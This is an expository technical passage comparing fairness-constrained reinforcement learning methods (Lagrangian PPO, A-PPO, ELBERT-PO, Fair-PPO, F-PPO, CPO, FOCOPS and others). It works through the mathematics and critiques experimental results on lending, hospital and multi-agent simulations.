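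None of the versions shared the server fairly. At a utilisation of 0.95, an equal share would be about 0.24, but the worst-off agent's highest average share was 0.06, under WQMIX before the constraint was added. The inequity score fell mainly because the best-off agent took less, and most of the difference went to agents in the middle.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested caps on λ of 2, 5, 7, 10, 12, 15 and 20, using SOTO with the same random seeds for each cap. With low caps, the inequity score stayed high and the worst-off agent received little. Both improved as the cap rose and levelled off at about 12 to 15, the range they recommend. Total reward hardly changed once the cap was moderate. The best cap depends on the units of the reward and the score, so a lender limiting a gap in true positive rates would have to repeat the test.

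## Fixed penalties and modified advantages in PPO

A lender can avoid tuning a multiplier by fixing the weight on unfairness before training. Several PPO methods do this, and they differ mainly in whether they add the fairness term to the reward, the advantage or the training objective. This choice determines whether the term affects the policy.

### A fixed weight in the two-rate example

Suppose the lender in the two-rate example maximises its return minus $w(a-b)^2$, where $w$ is fixed. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a gap of

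$$a-b=\frac{0.6}{1+0.4w}$$

A weight of 12.5 brings the gap to 0.1 and gives the same policy as the learned multiplier of 2.5, because the slope of the squared penalty at that gap is 2 × 12.5 × 0.1 = 2.5. A gap of 0.05 needs a weight of 27.5, and a gap of 0.01 needs 147.5. No finite weight brings the gap to zero, because the slope of the penalty vanishes as the gap closes. In PID control terms, a squared penalty is a proportional term without an integral term, so some error always remains.

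The penalty $w(|a-b|-0.1)_+$ applies only to the part of the gap that exceeds the budget. As the gap shrinks, the penalty's slope stays constant until the gap reaches the budget, so any weight of 2.5 or more stops the gap at exactly 0.1. Setting the weight too high does no harm in theory, although gradient steps may then jump back and forth across the limit.

A fixed weight on the squared gap is also right for only one set of conditions. If loans to group 2 were more profitable, so that the unconstrained gap was 30 points instead of 60, a weight of 12.5 would reduce the gap to 5 points and give up return unnecessarily. If the unconstrained gap were 90 points, the same weight would leave a gap of 15. With a learned multiplier, the gap would settle at 10 points in both cases.

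### R-PPO: a penalty in the reward

The simplest baseline of Yu and colleagues is R-PPO, which subtracts a charge from the reward whenever the running gap $\bar\Delta_t$ exceeds the budget:

$$r'_t=r_t-w\,(\bar\Delta_t-\varepsilon)_+$$

After each decision, the program updates the record, computes the gap and subtracts the penalty from the reward. It then runs ordinary PPO on the modified reward $r'_t$. Because the critic predicts future penalties as well as future profit, a decision that widens the gap many steps later gets a lower advantage.

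A penalty based on the running gap is noisy early in an episode. Suppose the record contains one qualified applicant from each group, and the policy accepts every applicant with probability 0.75. The policy is fair, but the lender has a 37.5% chance of accepting one applicant and refusing the other, which produces a gap of 100 percentage points.

The lending policy's only inputs are the current applicant's score and group, so its decisions cannot depend on whether the bank is over budget or which group is behind. It can learn acceptance rates that keep the gap small on average, but it cannot correct a gap that has already opened.

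### A-PPO: a penalty in the advantage

Yu and colleagues' own method, A-PPO, leaves the reward alone and changes the advantage. Let $\bar\Delta_{t-1}$ be the running gap before the decision at step $t$, and $\bar\Delta_t$ the gap after it. When $\bar\Delta_{t-1}$ is above the budget, the modified advantage is

$$\hat A^{\beta}_t=\beta_0\hat A_t-\beta_1\,(\bar\Delta_{t-1}-\varepsilon)-\beta_2\,(\bar\Delta_t-\bar\Delta_{t-1})_+$$

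and otherwise it is just $\beta_0\hat A_t$. The $\beta_1$ term, the threshold term, charges for being over budget. The $\beta_2$ term, the widening term, charges for a decision that makes the violation worse. The design comes from Lyapunov's theory of stability, in which a system is stable if a suitable measure of its distance from the target keeps falling.

Each round of training has four steps:

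1. Run the policy, and store the gap before and after each decision along with the usual data.
2. Compute the ordinary advantages from the reward critic.
3. Add the two fairness terms and take clipped PPO steps with the result.
4. Fit the critic to the reward alone.

Suppose the budget is 0.05, the gap is 0.20 with group 2 behind, and both fairness weights are 0.5. Refusing a qualified applicant from group 2 would widen the gap to 0.22, and accepting would narrow it to 0.19. The threshold term is −0.075 in both cases. The widening term is −0.01 for refusing and zero for accepting, so only the widening term distinguishes the two actions.

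### Why the threshold term cancels out

The policy gradient multiplies each advantage by $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. If we add a number $f(s)$ that is the same for every action in a state, its average contribution is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,f(s)\big]=f(s)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=f(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

because the action probabilities always sum to 1. For example, suppose a policy grants a loan with probability 0.8, and we take the gradient with respect to the log-odds of granting. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.2 for granting and −0.8 for refusing. A charge of 0.3 on both actions contributes 0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.3) = −0.048 from granting and 0.2 × (−0.8) × (−0.3) = +0.048 from refusing, which sum to zero.

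The threshold term is fixed before the action, so it adds noise to an unclipped gradient computed from the policy's own decisions but does not change its expected value. Subtracting the critic's prediction $V(s)$ does not bias the policy gradient for the same reason. R-PPO avoids this problem because its penalty enters the return of every earlier decision, and those decisions affected the gap.

The threshold term can still have side effects because PPO is not a plain policy gradient. On the first gradient step on a new batch, every probability ratio is 1, so nothing is clipped, and the term's average effect is zero. Later passes over the batch move the ratios away from 1, where they can be clipped, and also fit the policy to whichever actions happened to be sampled.

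To see what clipping does, suppose the old policy granted a loan with probability 0.8, and the advantages are 0.1 for granting and −0.4 for refusing. With a clip width of 0.2, PPO's objective rises until the new probability of granting reaches 0.96. If the threshold term subtracts 0.5 from both advantages, the objective peaks at 0.84 instead. The term therefore slows the move towards granting, whether or not that move would narrow the gap.

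Normalising all advantages by their standard deviation makes the ordinary advantages smaller when the threshold term varies a lot between states. In the lending and vaccination tasks, Yu and colleagues instead rescale each of the three terms by its minimum and maximum before adding them. A term that does not depend on the action is still the same for every action after this rescaling, except that one decision slightly affects the batch's minimum and maximum.

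The argument fails if the gap in the threshold term already includes the current decision. The formula for the attention task can be read this way, because its sums run up to and including step $t$. In that case we can split the charge into two parts:

$$\bar\Delta_t-\varepsilon=(\bar\Delta_{t-1}-\varepsilon)+(\bar\Delta_t-\bar\Delta_{t-1})$$

The first part cancels as before. The second part is the change due to the current decision, so the threshold term becomes a version of the widening term that also rewards narrowing the gap.

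Either way, a single decision has less effect on the fairness terms as the record grows. Refusing a qualified applicant lowers group 2's rate by 15 percentage points after 3 acceptances out of 4, but by only 0.075 points after 750 out of 1,000. As Xu and colleagues object, A-PPO also accounts for fairness only one step ahead, so its fairness terms ignore how a loan changes who can qualify next year. Retraining A-PPO with $\beta_1=0$ would show how much the threshold term contributes in practice.

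### ELBERT-PO: a gradient for the ratio

Xu and colleagues designed ELBERT-PO to account for the whole future. It maximises

$$J(\pi)-w\,D^2,\qquad D=z_1-z_2,\qquad z_g=\frac{M_g}{N_g}$$

where $z_g$ is the group's Long-term Benefit Rate, the ratio of accepted qualified applicants ($M_g$) to all qualified applicants ($N_g$). The ratio has no Bellman equation, but its gradient needs none. By the quotient rule,

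$$\nabla z_g=\frac{\nabla M_g}{N_g}-\frac{M_g\nabla N_g}{N_g^2}=\frac{\nabla M_g-z_g\nabla N_g}{N_g}$$

Both $M_g$ and $N_g$ are ordinary expected sums, so each has an ordinary policy gradient with its own critic and advantage. Putting these together gives an advantage that PPO can use directly:

$$\hat A^{\text{fair}}_t=\hat A_t-2wD\left[\frac{\hat A^{M}_{1,t}-z_1\hat A^{N}_{1,t}}{N_1}-\frac{\hat A^{M}_{2,t}-z_2\hat A^{N}_{2,t}}{N_2}\right]$$

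Suppose group 1 is ahead by 10 points, $w=12.5$, $z_2=0.65$ and $N_2=20$. Compared with the policy's average action, a loan to group 2 raises the group's expected number of accepted qualified applicants by 0.5 and of all qualified applicants by 0.2. The fairness part of the advantage is 2.5 × (0.5 − 0.65 × 0.2)/20, or about 0.046. If the loan didn't change the number of qualified applicants, the fairness part would be 0.0625. Helping people become creditworthy therefore counts slightly against a loan, because the lender then has more qualified applicants to accept.

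With two groups, the method needs five critics, one for the reward and two for each group.

```
repeat:
    run the policy and record a batch of decisions
    estimate M and N for each group from the batch
    z₁ = M₁/N₁,  z₂ = M₂/N₂,  D = z₁ − z₂

    for each mini-batch:
        compute advantages for the reward, both M's and both N's
        combine them into the fair advantage
        take a clipped PPO step
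        fit the five critics
```

The bracketed term in the formula resembles the earlier band constraints, which keep both groups close to a target rate $c$. ELBERT-PO replaces $c$ with each group's current rate, re-estimated from every batch, so the lender can still choose its overall level of lending.

With more than two groups, $D$ becomes the difference between the highest and lowest rates. Only those two groups would affect the gradient, even if a third was almost level with the highest. Xu and colleagues replace the maximum and minimum by smooth versions:

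$$D_{\text{soft}}=\frac1k\log\sum_g e^{k z_g}+\frac1k\log\sum_g e^{-k z_g},\qquad D\le D_{\text{soft}}\le D+\frac{2\log M}{k}$$

Here $M$ is the number of groups, and $k$ controls how sharp the approximation is. Suppose five sites have rates of 80%, 78%, 60%, 58% and 50%. With $k=20$, the value used in the experiments, 59% of the downward pressure falls on the highest site and 39% on the second. The approximation can be rough: five sites with equal rates have a soft gap of 0.16, although their true gap is zero. In tests on the attention task, $k=1$ left a larger true gap than $k=20$ and $k=100$, which ended with the same gap.

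Xu and colleagues state their problem with a limit on the gap, but the objective they train on omits that limit, so the user must find a weight that produces the desired gap. The squared penalty also does not remove the duality gap that ratios can cause. In the earlier example with policies P and Q, the best permitted mixture uses Q 20% of the time, and no weight on the squared gap makes that mixture optimal.

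The quotient rule does not require a fixed weight. Replacing $2wD$ in the fair advantage with $\lambda_+-\lambda_-$ and adding the usual dual updates gives a Lagrangian version that targets a chosen budget, though it would still lack the guarantee of a zero duality gap.

### Are weights more arbitrary than budgets?

Yu and colleagues make two objections to putting a penalty in the reward. The user has to choose the weights in advance, so anyone affected by the policy can question whether those weights contain a problematic trade-off. A single combined reward may also encourage reward hacking, in which the policy scores well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, it might collect small, safe rewards to avoid the penalty and never achieve its overall goal.

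The weights are hard to justify from the published settings. The table lists them for the basic version of each task, with the three A-PPO weights in the order $\beta_0$, $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$.

| Task | R-PPO | A-PPO (Yu and colleagues) | A-PPO (Xu and colleagues) | ELBERT-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.25, 0.25 | 200,000 |
| Attention | 10 | 0.05, 0.32, 0.63 | 1, 0.15, 0.15 | 50 |
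| Vaccination | 0.1 | 0.6, 0.15, 0.25 | 1, 0.1, 0.1 | 10 |

For a harder version of the attention task, Xu and colleagues raised ELBERT-PO's weight from 50 to 20,000. An applicant or a regulator cannot infer from these weights how much unfairness to expect.

The same objection applies to A-PPO. It still has three weights and a threshold. Moving the penalty from the reward to the advantage does not remove the trade-off, because advantages are also measured in units of return. On the attention task, the widening term had 12.6 times the weight of the ordinary advantage in Yu and colleagues' runs, but only 0.15 times in Xu and colleagues' runs, so the two teams tested very different versions of A-PPO.

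Both a budget and a fixed weight are choices, and there is no mathematical reason to accept a gap of 5 points but not one of 6. Unlike a weight, though, a budget has a meaning outside the program, as the largest gap allowed.

The argument about reward hacking is weaker. When Lagrangian PPO settles on a multiplier, its policy maximises a combined reward with that multiplier as the weight. An exploit that raises this reward works equally well whether a person or a dual update chose the weight. A learned multiplier prevents failures caused by a badly chosen weight, such as a lender that stops lending because the penalty is far too large. It does not prevent a policy from exploiting a flaw in the fairness measure, such as by giving useless vaccine doses to people who are already infected.

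### Fair-PPO

The methods so far act on the reward or the advantage. Fair-PPO, by La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, instead subtracts a penalty from PPO's whole objective:

$$L^{\text{PPO}}_t-w\Big(\alpha\,\big|\bar G_1-\bar G_0\big|+\beta\,\big|\bar V_1(s_t)-\bar V_0(s_t)\big|\Big)$$

The backward-looking part, with weight $\alpha$, compares the average total rewards of two groups, $\bar G_1$ and $\bar G_0$, in the last episode. The forward-looking part, with weight $\beta$, compares the critics' average predictions for the two groups. La Malfa and colleagues call the criterion demographic parity, but it is a form of return parity because it compares rewards, not acceptance rates. They also test two variants. One compares groups only among individuals who share a legitimate attribute, such as medical priority.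 The other compares each individual's reward with what it would be if everyone's group membership were reversed.

As printed, the backward-looking part has a problem similar to that of A-PPO's threshold term. The totals $\bar G_1$ and $\bar G_0$ are recorded numbers that do not contain the policy's weights, so subtracting them from the objective does not change its gradient. The forward-looking part does have a gradient, but it acts on the critic, making its predictions for the two groups more alike. This could change the policy indirectly, through weights shared with the critic or through distorted advantages. The backward-looking part can influence the policy if the program feeds the recorded gap into the rewards or advantages, but the published formula does not include this step.

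The experiments trained one policy for each of 25 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Setting both to zero gives plain PPO.

#### Berry harvesting

In the Allelopathic Harvest game, agents move around a grid and eat berries. One camp prefers red berries and the other blue. Agents can ripen bushes, change their colour and obstruct members of the other camp. Half the agents in each camp are impaired and can move only every second turn. The fairness penalty uses impaired and unimpaired agents as its two groups. Training ran for 1,000 episodes of 3,000 steps.

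An earlier version of the paper, which La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published under the same title, gives the losses in detail. Fair-PPO reduced the reward gap between fast and slow agents by up to 50–60%. The four fairest settings had these results:

| α, β | Remaining gap | Change in slow agents' reward | Change in fast agents' reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.25 | 0.23 | −53% | −56% |
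| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.26 | −50% | −52% |
| 1, 1 | 0.29 | −47% | −47% |
| 0.25, 0.25 | 0.29 | −44% | −45% |

La Malfa and colleagues point out that neither group loses much more reward than the other, but this means most of the improvement comes from everyone earning less. If all rewards fall by 47%, the difference between the groups' average rewards also falls by 47%, and slow agents still earn the same fraction of what fast agents earn. Even in the fairest setting, the ratio of slow to fast agents' rewards rose by only about 7%. The penalty was meant to help the slow agents, but they lost half their reward.

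The variant with reversed group membership was harder to satisfy. It improved on plain PPO only with high weights, and under the fairest policy fast agents lost 38% of their reward and slow agents lost 42%. Across all variants, the gap did not fall steadily as either weight rose. The largest reduction under the basic criterion came with no backward-looking penalty.

The 2026 paper compares Fair-PPO with FEN and SOTO, the fairness methods for teams of agents mentioned earlier. In the berry game, Fair-PPO and SOTO achieved similar combinations of fairness and reward. FEN had the smallest gap between groups but much lower rewards and greater inequality among individuals, because its agents ate berries until the supply ran out. Agents with the fairest Fair-PPO policies spent more of their time ripening bushes, which helps other agents, while those with the least fair policies spent more of it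 eating.

#### A simulated hospital

HospitalSim has three learning agents. One sends patients to one of six wards, another assigns nurses and robots to escort patients who need help moving, and the third moves doctors to crowded wards. The hospital receives 300 patients per twelve-hour day. Some have a mobility impairment that slows them down and can delay their treatment. The penalty compares the rewards of impaired and unimpaired patients, who are not the learning agents. Training ran for 2,000 simulated days and testing for 500.

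| Method | Patients treated per day | Reward gap | Wait for escort (minutes) | Sent to the best ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 105.92 | 6.83 | 3.94 | 6.01% |
| Fair-PPO (0.25, 0.25) | 105.74 | 6.98 | 4.01 | 6.04% |
| Fair-PPO (0.25, 0.5) | 105.84 | 6.62 | 3.94 | 6.00% |
| Fair-PPO (0.5, 0.25) | 68.69 | 5.31 | 4.07 | 3.83% |
| FEN | 223.17 | 11.76 | 4.54 | 19.65% |
| SOTO | 240.03 | 9.10 | 4.51 | 27.64% |

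The fairest Fair-PPO policy reduced the gap by 22% compared with PPO but treated 35% fewer patients. Another setting reduced the gap by 3% while treating almost as many patients as PPO, and a third widened it slightly. La Malfa and colleagues link the smaller gap to shorter waits for an escort. The fairest policy did have shorter waits than FEN and SOTO, but its waits were longer than plain PPO's. A hospital would have strong reasons to prefer SOTO, which treated more than twice as many patients as PPO, although its gap was one-third larger.

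A second comparison, which measured the gap separately for high-, medium- and low-priority patients, casts doubt on the size of these effects. Plain PPO treated only 63.85 patients per day, 40% fewer than in the first comparison, although it has no penalty that could differ between the two. This drop is larger than the 35% loss of the fairest policy above, so variation between training runs could explain that loss. In the second comparison, three Fair-PPO policies lowered the gap for low-priority patients from 8.10 to between 7.44 and 7.63, but all three slightly raised it for medium-priority patients and two raised it for high-priority patients.

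### Separating short-term and long-term fairness

A single penalty on decisions may not close the gap in people's circumstances. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Lear and Zhang, 2024) therefore treats short-term fairness in decisions and long-term fairness in circumstances as separate requirements. Its method, F-PPO, overrules some of the policy's decisions to control short-term fairness and modifies the advantage to control long-term fairness.

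In the lending task, the short-term measure is the difference in true positive rates over the last 300 steps. Unlike the running gap, it does not become less sensitive as the episode goes on. After the policy picks an action, a filter switches to the other action if that would make this difference smaller and the policy's probabilities for the two actions differ by less than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the filter can switch the action only when the policy's probability of granting the loan is between 40% and 60%.

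The threshold is zero for the first iterations of training and then rises, following $1-0.985^{\,i-17}$ at iteration $i$. By the end of the 350 iterations it is 0.993, and the filter can overrule any decision that the policy makes with a probability below about 99.7%. Much of the short-term fairness may therefore come from the filter rather than from what the policy has learned.

PPO then trains on the altered decisions. Hu and colleagues argue that this needs no statistical correction, but the altered actions no longer follow the policy's own probabilities, so the cancellation described above fails. If a policy grants half of all loans and the filter turns every refusal into a grant, the batch contains only grants, and subtracting the same number from every advantage makes granting less likely. Subtracting the critic's prediction, which normally doesn't bias the update, can bias it here.

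The long-term measure is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two groups' credit scores, the average number of points by which one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. If the distance is 0.5 points and the probability of acceptance under a lending rule changes by at most 0.2 per point of credit score, the groups' acceptance rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. Hu and colleagues prove a similar bound for true positive rates. Both bounds apply to rules that ignore group membership, but their own policy can use it.

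With $W_t$ as the distance at step $t$, the term added to the advantage is

$$\begin{cases}\min(0,\;W_t-W_{t+1}) & \text{if the short-term gap is above 0.05}\\ \max(0,\;W_t-W_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When short-term fairness is poor, the term penalises decisions that push the groups' scores apart, and when short-term fairness is good, it rewards decisions that bring them together. Otherwise, the advantage is unchanged, so the two goals do not conflict. Unlike A-PPO's threshold term, this term does not cancel out, because $W_{t+1}$ depends on the decision.

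In the lending experiment, PPO, A-PPO, F-PPO and a rule that equalised true positive rates at every step earned similar rewards. All except plain PPO kept the short-term gap below 0.1. The gap between the groups' credit scores shrank over time under F-PPO but grew under A-PPO, which ended with the widest gap. In the attention task, A-PPO had the best short-term fairness but was among the worst on long-term fairness and reward. These comparisons favour F-PPO because A-PPO did not train on the long-term measure, but they show that equal true positive rates can coexist with a growing gap in credit scores.

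PPO-C, Lear and Zhang's method, penalizes the squared difference between the groups' expected qualification gains with a fixed weight. It also limits policy changes with a penalty instead of clipping. As in the two-rate example, a finite weight on a squared gap generally does not close the gap completely.

A second version, PPO-Cb, adds a term for benefit fairness, the requirement that people who would gain equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. For a person from each group, with loan probabilities $p$ and $p'$ and expected benefits $B$ and $B'$, the penalty is

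$$\xi\,\frac{|p-p'|}{\xi+|B-B'|}$$

averaged over all such pairs. The small constant $\xi$ sets how similar the benefits must be for the comparison to matter. If the loan probabilities are 0.8 and 0.5 and the benefits are equal, the penalty is 0.3. With $\xi=0.1$ and benefits that differ by 0.5, it is only 0.05.

Lear and Zhang tested PPO-C and PPO-Cb in three lending simulations, with repayment probabilities estimated from real loan data. Both had a smaller difference in qualification gains than PPO, A-PPO and a version of F-PPO without the filter, none of which trains on that difference. PPO-C's profits were competitive with those of the other methods. PPO-Cb usually earned less, although it made a reasonable profit in one simulation where A-PPO did poorly.

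They also measured how the policies reduced the difference. A policy's direct effect comes from who gets loans and how much each loan helps, while its delayed effect comes from how earlier loans change people's later states. Even with a long-term objective, PPO changed the direct effect more than the delayed effect during training, especially with PPO-Cb.

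## Constrained policy updates and value-based methods

Lagrangian PPO can exceed the fairness limit for much of training, because its multiplier rises only after a violation. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) instead predicts how unfair each new policy would be before adopting it, and picks one that should meet the limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) developed CPO in *Constrained Policy Optimization* for robots that have to stay safe while they learn.

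### Enforcing the limit at every update

CPO has to predict the cost of a policy that it has never run. An exact formula links the old policy $\pi$ to a new policy $\pi'$:

$$C(\pi')-C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^c_\pi(s,a)\big]$$

Here $A^c_\pi$ is the cost advantage under the old policy, and $d^{\pi'}$ is the share of discounted time that the new policy spends in each state. CPO only has data from the old policy, so it uses $d^{\pi}$ in place of $d^{\pi'}$. This approximation has the correct value and slope at the old policy, so it is accurate for small changes. CPO keeps changes small with a trust region, which limits the average KL divergence, a measure of how much the new action probabilities differ from the old ones, to at most $\delta$. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds on the same approximation and trust region.

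Solving this problem exactly for a neural network is too expensive, so CPO simplifies it again. Let $x$ be the change in the network's weights, $g$ and $v$ the gradients of return and cost, and $e=C(\pi)-\varepsilon$ the current excess over the budget. CPO solves

$$\max_x\ g^{\top}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad e+v^{\top}x\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,x^{\top}Fx\le\delta$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how fast the KL divergence grows in each direction. The solution is

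$$x=\frac{1}{\mu}\,F^{-1}\big(g-\lambda v\big)$$

The multiplier λ again weights the cost, and μ is a second multiplier, for the trust region. CPO computes both from scratch at every update.

Suppose the lender in the two-rate example accepts 70% of qualified applicants in group 1 and 50% in group 2, and its budget for the gap is 10 percentage points. For simplicity, let the trust region be a circle of radius 0.1 around the current pair of rates. At these rates, the return has a slope of 3 in group 1's rate and −1 in group 2's. The best permitted step leaves group 1 at 70% and raises group 2 to 60%. This step corresponds to λ = 3 and brings the gap to the limit in one update, while the return falls from 5.3 to 5.15. At the next update, λ is 2.5 and both rates rise by about 7 points. The gap stays at 10 points and the return reaches 5.17, close to the best permitted value of 5.175.

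With a radius of 0.05, no step from the starting point can reach the limit. CPO then ignores return and takes the longest permitted step that reduces the cost:

$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{v^{\top}F^{-1}v}}\;F^{-1}v$$

This recovery step lowers group 1's rate by 3.5 points and raises group 2's by the same amount, which leaves a gap of 13 points. The next update can reduce the gap to the budget.

CPO can also find the best permitted mixture in the earlier example of policies P and Q, where no multiplier made that mixture optimal. If CPO starts at P and adjusts the share of Q directly, it raises the share until the gap reaches 20 points. It needs only the current gap and its gradient, and the gradient of a true positive rate can be computed with the quotient rule.

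### Why CPO can still exceed the budget

If CPO solved its trust-region problem exactly, starting from a policy within the budget, the cost of the new policy would satisfy

$$C(\pi')\le\varepsilon+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,m}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $m$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. With $\delta=0.01$, $m=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the permitted excess is 140. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. With $\gamma=0.9$ the excess is about 1.3, out of a possible 10. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that subtracts the possible error from the budget and so guarantees that the limit holds. They did not use it because its steps would be too small when γ is close to 1.

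In practice, the algorithm has further errors because it linearizes curved functions, approximates $F^{-1}$, and estimates the gap and both gradients from a batch of decisions. It then shortens the step until the new policy appears to meet the limits, but it checks those limits on the same batch.

For fairness constraints, CPO's weakest point is probably its reliance on each batch in turn. When one group is small, the measured gap is so noisy that a lender with a 5-point limit on the gap would often use a whole update to correct a gap that does not exist. Lagrangian PPO with a small step size averages such errors over many batches.

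Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin by constraining the original cost plus the predicted probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. This made up for almost all of the approximation error. In their tests, robots earned rewards for running in a circle or collecting apples while staying inside a boundary or avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while ordinary dual updates with the same trust region often overshot or undershot it. Results with fixed penalties were very sensitive to the penalty weight. With a four-legged robot, a weight of 1 led to huge costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward. In the later Safety Gym tests, CPO exceeded the limit far more than Lagrangian PPO did.

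Chi and colleagues tried to adapt CPO to return parity in a recommender system, but training did not converge. They suspect this was because CPO expects the cost to be a fixed function of state and action, while their cost, the difference in reward between two groups, keeps changing.

### FOCOPS

CPO's most computationally intensive operation uses $F^{-1}$, a matrix with one row and one column per network weight. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), or FOCOPS, avoids this operation by first choosing action probabilities without regard to the network and then training the network to match them.

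If the current policy $\pi_k$ meets the limit, the best new policy within the trust region has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_k(a\mid s)}{Z(s)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{A(s,a)-\lambda A^c(s,a)}{\mu}\Big)$$

$Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The exponent contains the combined advantage from Lagrangian PPO, and a smaller μ lets the policy move further. Suppose a policy grants half of all loans in some state, λ is 2.5, and granting has a reward advantage of 0.4 and a cost advantage of 0.2. Refusing has advantages of −0.4 and −0.2. The combined advantages are then −0.1 for granting and 0.1 for refusing. The target probability of granting is 45% with μ = 1 and 12% with μ = 0.1.

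The second step, called projection, trains the network on recorded decisions, using ordinary gradients to minimise its KL divergence from $\pi^*$. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) explains that λ and μ solve a separate, small optimisation problem that depends on how much of the budget remains. Belouadah and colleagues classify FOCOPS as a primal–dual method, a family that also includes Lagrangian PPO.

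Like CPO, FOCOPS has an approximate bound on its worst-case constraint violation. "First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space" reports that FOCOPS performed better than CPO on simulated robots while approximately satisfying the constraints. Projecting the target policy onto a neural network adds error, because the network may be unable to match the target probabilities in every state at once.

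### Fairness from the first episode

A lender that learns from real applicants needs a stronger guarantee than a bound that may exceed any possible cost. In *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023) require every policy used during learning to be fair. They call their criterion demographic parity, but it is a form of return parity that uses the groups' own reward, which may differ from the lender's profit. In their lending task, applicants get a reward of 1 for each loan they receive, so the average number of loans per applicant must be nearly equal in the two groups.

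Their guarantee covers tasks with finitely many states and requires a starting policy that is known to be fair with room to spare. Its gap may be at most $\varepsilon_0$, which is smaller than the budget ε. A lender that grants every loan meets this condition with a gap of zero, although it may lose money. Without such a policy, the lender could be unfair in the very first episode. Each episode then proceeds as follows:

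1. Estimate rewards and transition probabilities from the record so far, with margins of error.
2. For each pair of groups, compare a high estimate of one group's return with a low estimate of the other's, in both directions.
3. If the starting policy's gap, measured this way, is still above $(\varepsilon+\varepsilon_0)/2$, run the starting policy again to collect more data.
4. Otherwise, use linear programming to find the most profitable policy whose gap, measured this way, is within the budget.

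Suppose a policy would give members of group 1 an estimated 5.0 ± 0.3 loans each and members of group 2 an estimated 4.6 ± 0.2. The estimated gap is 0.4, but the algorithm uses the largest gap these margins allow, which is 5.3 − 4.4 = 0.9. With a budget of 0.5, it would reject this policy until it had more data.

Satija and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, no policy exceeds the budget in any episode. The guarantee covers expected returns, so chance can still produce unequal numbers of loans in a particular run. They also bound the regret, which is the total profit lost compared with always using the best fair policy. The bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, plus a fixed amount for the episodes spent on the starting policy. The bound on the average loss per episode therefore roughly halves when the number of episodes quadruples. Learning is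 slower when the margin between $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon$ is smaller.

In the lending test, a refusal could lower the credit scores of the disadvantaged group but not those of the other group. The algorithm had close to zero violations whether the disadvantaged group made up 10%, 50% or 90% of applicants. A baseline that treated its estimates as exact lost much less profit but violated the constraint many times.

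#### The deep version

For larger problems, Satija and colleagues give each group its own policy network and update one group at a time. A CPO-style constraint keeps that group's predicted return within ε of the others. They built two versions on PPO, one using FOCOPS and the other a learned multiplier. Neither version has the tabular algorithm's guarantee.

They tested both on simulated robots, with ten random seeds. One task used three versions of a running robot: a standard one, one with feet twice as large and one with ten times the friction. When the gap in return was limited to 1,000, plain PPO exceeded the limit, while both fair versions stayed within it throughout training. With a limit of 10,000, which no method reached, the fair versions achieved about the same return as plain PPO.

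In the second task, small and large agents moved through a maze with a shortcut that only the small ones fitted through. Even the untrained policy brought small agents to the goal sooner, so every method started from an unfair policy with a large gap between the groups. The fair versions reduced the gap to the budget of 0.5 and held it there, partly by delaying the small agents' learning until the large agents could reach the goal reliably. The FOCOPS version achieved only slightly more return than the Lagrangian one. Satija and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint can make the better-off group worse off without helping the other, and they warn against using it where that would be inappropriate.

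### Action values and a weight that changes over time

Value-based methods learn the action value $Q(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. When there are only a few actions, the program can choose the one with the highest value. For continuous actions, methods such as TD3 train a second network, the actor, to produce actions with high $Q$ values as estimated by the first network, the critic.

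Yin and colleagues use TD3 for a lender that sets an acceptance threshold for each group at every step. Their version, R-TD3, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\tau=1}^{H}\big((1-\lambda_\tau)\,\text{loss}_\tau+\lambda_\tau\,\text{disparity}_\tau\big)\Big],\qquad \lambda_\tau=\frac{\tau}{H}$$

Although this method is described as a Lagrangian relaxation, its weight on disparity follows a fixed schedule and it sets no disparity budget. In an episode of 150 steps, disparity has one-ninth of the weight of loss at step 15 and nine times its weight at step 135, and loss has no weight at the last step. The lender can therefore accept early unfairness if that leads to a population in which fairness later adds little loss.

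#### L-UCBFair

Their other method, L-UCBFair, learns its multiplier and has a mathematical guarantee. It estimates one action value for reward and one for fairness, and adds a bonus to both where data are scarce. It divides the possible thresholds into regions and favours those with a high combined value, in which fairness is weighted by the multiplier. After each episode, it adjusts the multiplier with a capped dual update.

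The guarantee relies on several assumptions:

- Some policy meets the fairness limit with room to spare.
- The correct multiplier is below a known cap.
- Rewards, fairness and transition probabilities are all linear in $d$ known features of the state and action.
- Those features change smoothly with the action.

Under these assumptions, with high probability, both the regret and the total fairness violation over $K$ episodes are at most of order

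$$H^2\sqrt{d^3K}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The violation is a net total, so an episode that is fairer than required can cancel one that is less fair. The guarantee of Satija and colleagues allows no such exchange.

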